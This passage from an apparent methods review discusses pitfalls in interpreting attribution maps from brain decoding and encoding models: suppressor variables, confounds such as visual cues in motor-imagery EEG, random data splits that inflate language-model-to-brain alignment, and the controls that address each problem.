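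Haufe and colleagues similarly distinguish a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function originates, from the designer of a brain-computer interface, who mainly needs accurate decoding. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that an explanation may suggest changing a suppressor to change the model's output, even though this would have no effect on the real-world target. It is therefore correct to credit a suppressor when describing the model, but a mistake to read that credit as a statement about the brain.

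### Faithful maps and familiar maps

In real recordings, researchers don't know which voxels carry the signal, so they often compare attributions with a standard brain map. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack did this in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), using convolutional networks that decoded mental states from fMRI. Their data came from 44 people moving their fingers, toes or tongue, 44 people doing a memory task with pictures, and 58 people experiencing heat pain or thinking about a break-up. The standard map came from a general linear model, which tests each voxel separately for an association with the mental state.

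DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP were generally better at finding the voxels that the decoder needed. The gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM generally agreed better with the standard map. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend the first group for understanding the decoder and the second for studying how mental states relate to brain activity.

The first recommendation follows from their results, but the second is doubtful. A standard map is built from averages of the same kind of activity maps that the decoder receives as input, so an attribution method that mostly copies its input could agree well with the standard map. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation nearly does this in image classifiers. Copying can't explain why the plain gradient also agreed well, but it shows that agreement doesn't have to come from anything the decoder learned.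 If the standard map is the criterion for a good attribution, the researcher could use that map instead. A decoder is most interesting where it finds information that separate tests of each voxel miss, but a correct attribution would differ from the standard map there and so count as a failure.

Simulations avoid this because the researcher knows where the signal is. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) used simulated electroencephalography (EEG), or electrical activity recorded from the scalp, to test 12 methods that use a backward pass. Several proved unreliable when the researchers randomized the network's weights or the labels. One of these was the plain gradient, which had passed both tests on photographs. A method's performance on images is therefore a poor guide to its performance on brain recordings.

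### Decoding the arrow instead of the imagined movement

An attribution that looks wrong can reveal a flaw in the experiment. In motor imagery, a person imagines moving the left or right hand, and a decoder identifies which hand from EEG. An arrow on the screen usually tells the person which hand to imagine moving. In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoders use the brain's response to the arrow instead of the imagined movement. They trained each decoder twice, on recordings that began when the arrow appeared and on recordings of the same length that began half a second later.

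| Decoder, tested on new people | Gain from including the arrow's onset, first dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet, a convolutional network | 12.6 points | 5.4 points |
| REVE, a large pre-trained transformer | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| A standard linear method | −3.2 points | −3.3 points |

The linear method uses the average power of the signal over the whole recording, so it can't easily use a brief response to the arrow. In the first dataset, of 85 people, the networks' attributions were concentrated in the first half second and at electrodes over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. With the later recordings, the attributions were spread over the whole trial and were highest at the electrodes over the motor cortex, as neuroscientists would expect. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave similar maps.

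These maps were useful, but they did not show how to fix the problem. After Trocellier and colleagues removed the three parietal electrodes and retrained DeepConvNet, its accuracy was still higher when the recordings included the arrow's onset (84.3%) than when they did not (75.1%). As in the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), the retrained network could still get the same information from the rest of its input. Starting the recording later is a better remedy, but the arrow stayed on screen for 1.25 seconds in this dataset, so the later recordings may still contain some response to it.

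### Plausible maps

A plausible attribution map is weaker evidence for trusting a decoder than an implausible one is for distrusting it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) examined six EEG foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on large collections of unlabelled recordings. The attributions often highlighted the expected electrodes, such as those over the motor cortex for movement tasks. They call this necessary but not sufficient evidence that a decoder is trustworthy.

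That is the right conclusion, and their other results support it. In two movement datasets, most models lost more accuracy when the researchers zeroed a control region than when they zeroed the region that should carry the signal. They blame eye movements for this, and left both datasets out of the attribution analysis. This kept contaminated data out of the maps, but the datasets would have been a good test of whether the maps could expose the contamination.

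How the researchers removed channels also mattered. The model BrainOmni lost 12.8 percentage points when each channel had a 50% chance of being set to zero, but only 2.4 when they left those channels out of the input. Much of a channel's apparent importance can therefore come from the model's reaction to the zeros, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline.

In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) used decoders that predict an image's embedding from fMRI. The embeddings came from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, or from versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial attacks. To see which parts of the picture v mattered, they covered small areas and measured the fall in

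F = d(x)·φ(v),

where d(x) is the embedding decoded from the brain activity x and φ(v) is the network's embedding of the picture. The resistant versions gave better decoding and very different maps. The top 1% of pixels had an overlap of less than 0.1 with those for ordinary CLIP.

Covering part of the picture changes only φ(v), since the brain activity stays the same. The maps could differ because the image networks respond to different pixels, even if the decoders extract the same information from the brain. A useful control would be to replace d(x) with the network's own embedding of the uncovered picture. If those maps differed just as much, the original difference would not be evidence about the brain. Bok and colleagues interpret the maps cautiously, noting that there is no ground truth for what the maps should show.

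### Correlated features in encoding models

Encoding models predict responses from stimuli, the same direction in which the brain works, which makes their weights easier to interpret. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* explains that a positive weight means higher values of the feature go with a stronger neural signal. But this holds reliably only if the features are uncorrelated, because suppressors can occur among stimulus features too. Suppose a voxel responds to the number of content words, and the model's features are the total number of words and the number of function words. The best weights are 1 for total words and −1 for function words, although function words have no effect on the voxel.

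A model can also leave out the feature that matters. Suppose a voxel's response equals the word rate n, and a researcher predicts it from a language feature ℓ = n + u, where u reflects meaning, is independent of n and has the same variance. The language feature explains half of the variance in the response, and an attribution gives it all the credit. Adding n to the model corrects this under ordinary least squares, which gives n a weight of 1 and ℓ a weight of 0. But ridge regression spreads weight over correlated features. If n has a variance of 1 and the penalty λ equals the number of readings, the weights are 0.4 for n and 0.2 for ℓ, so the language feature still gets credit.

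Variance partitioning, which Rahimi and colleagues used to control for acoustic features, measures how much a feature improves the prediction of held-out responses. Here the unique variance of ℓ is R²(n and ℓ) − R²(n) = 1 − 1 = 0, which correctly shows that ℓ adds nothing to the prediction from n.

The calculation works only if the researcher measures the confound well. If the measured word rate contains an independent error with the same variance as n, it explains 1/2 of the voxel's variance alone and 2/3 together with ℓ. The language feature then has a unique variance of 1/6, even though the voxel follows only the word rate. Variance partitioning doesn't solve the suppressor problem either. In the two-channel decoder, channel 1 alone explains 1/2 of the signal's variance and both channels together explain all of the signal's variance, so channel 2 has a unique variance of 1/2.

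### Language models and the passage of time

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much simple confounds can explain. It re-examines an influential study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which found that the language model GPT2-XL predicted brain responses better than 42 other models. That study split the data at random, so sentences from one passage could be in both the training and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can do well on such a split just by treating neighbouring moments as similar.

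To test this, Hadidi and colleagues built a null model, OASM, that contains no information about language. It represents moments from the same passage similarly and moments from different passages as unrelated. With random splits, it predicted the responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. They then calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL the null model could also explain:

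Ω = 1 − [R²(both) − R²(OASM)] / R²(GPT2-XL).

The result was over 80% for people reading passages, over 50% for recordings from electrodes on the brain, and nearly 100% for people listening to stories. Keeping each passage, sentence or story entirely within either the training or the test data reduced the null model's score to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell, but remained significantly higher.

The split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL seemed most brain-like. For the passages, early and late layers scored highest with random splits, while middle layers scored highest when passages stayed together. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations of the words. Someone who chose a layer by its score and then computed word attributions could therefore be explaining a layer that scored highest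 only because of how the data were split.

Hadidi and colleagues also report that position and word rate predicted responses about as well as trained language models did, and fully accounted for the success of untrained ones. They don't dismiss the whole field, since most studies already avoid random splits. Models that use context did better than fixed word embeddings in all three datasets, so some of the alignment probably reflects language.

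### Predictions for unfamiliar images

An encoding model may also fail on stimuli unlike those used to fit it. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports responses to 8,233 natural images in the visual cortex of seven monkeys, mostly in IT. The researchers fitted models to three quarters of the images and tested them on the remaining quarter, which had, for example, the highest contrast or saturation. Across eight networks, the models kept only 20% to 66% of the predictive accuracy they had on randomly chosen test images. Some of the drop may come from the narrower range of the test images, but a model that has captured how the neurons work should lose little accuracy under such simple changes.

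Most attribution methods evaluate the model on altered images, for which the readout may mispredict the neuron's responses. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, for example, uses darker, lower-contrast versions of the original photograph. Recording the neuron's responses to a few of these images would show whether the model predicts them accurately.

Prince and colleagues synthesised images for IT neurons and found that two models that predict equally well on familiar images can rely on different features. Hadidi and colleagues also found that no type of context-sensitive language model was consistently best once they used sound splits and the best way of extracting activations for each model. We therefore can't tell from a good score which model's attributions to believe.

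### Which control answers which problem

| Problem | Control | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder uses a channel to cancel noise | Activation pattern | Whether the signal originates there or only reaches it |
| A known confound could explain the prediction | Variance partitioning | Confounds that the researcher omitted or measured badly |
| Slow drifts or the network's architecture could explain the score | Test data from separate passages, null models, random networks | Confounds tied to the stimulus itself |
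| Another model predicts equally well | Comparing attributions across models | Errors that the models share |
| The model may be wrong about the highlighted features | New stimuli or interventions chosen from the attribution | Whether the result extends to other stimuli |

Agreement across models is the easiest of these to overrate. In the motor-imagery study, attributions from two very different networks and three methods all highlighted the parietal electrodes. The decoders did use those electrodes, but the electrodes had little to do with imagining a movement.

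New stimuli provide a stronger test because the model's predictions for them can turn out to be wrong. If an attribution method identifies one word as driving a voxel's predicted response, the researcher can replace that word with one of similar length and frequency that the model predicts will have little effect. She should record the predicted change before scanning anyone. If several models fit the old data equally well, the most informative stimuli are those for which the models' predictions differ most.

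Interventions on the brain can test a claim about a region if the researcher measures the right outcome. Suppose the noise d in the two-channel example comes from a neighbouring brain area. Setting channel 2 to zero on a computer changes the decoder's output from s to s + d. But silencing the neighbouring area removes d from both channels, so the decoder still returns s. If the behaviour that depends on s also stays the same, the area was only a source of noise, even if channel 2 had a high attribution score.
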